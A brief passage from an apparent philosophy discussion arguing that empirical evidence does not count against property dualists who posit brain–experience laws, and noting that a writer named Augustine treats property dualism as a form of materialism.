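None of this evidence counts against property dualists who believe in laws linking brain states to experiences, since they make the same predictions as materialists. Augustine recognises this, and in his argument he treats property dualism as a form of materialism.
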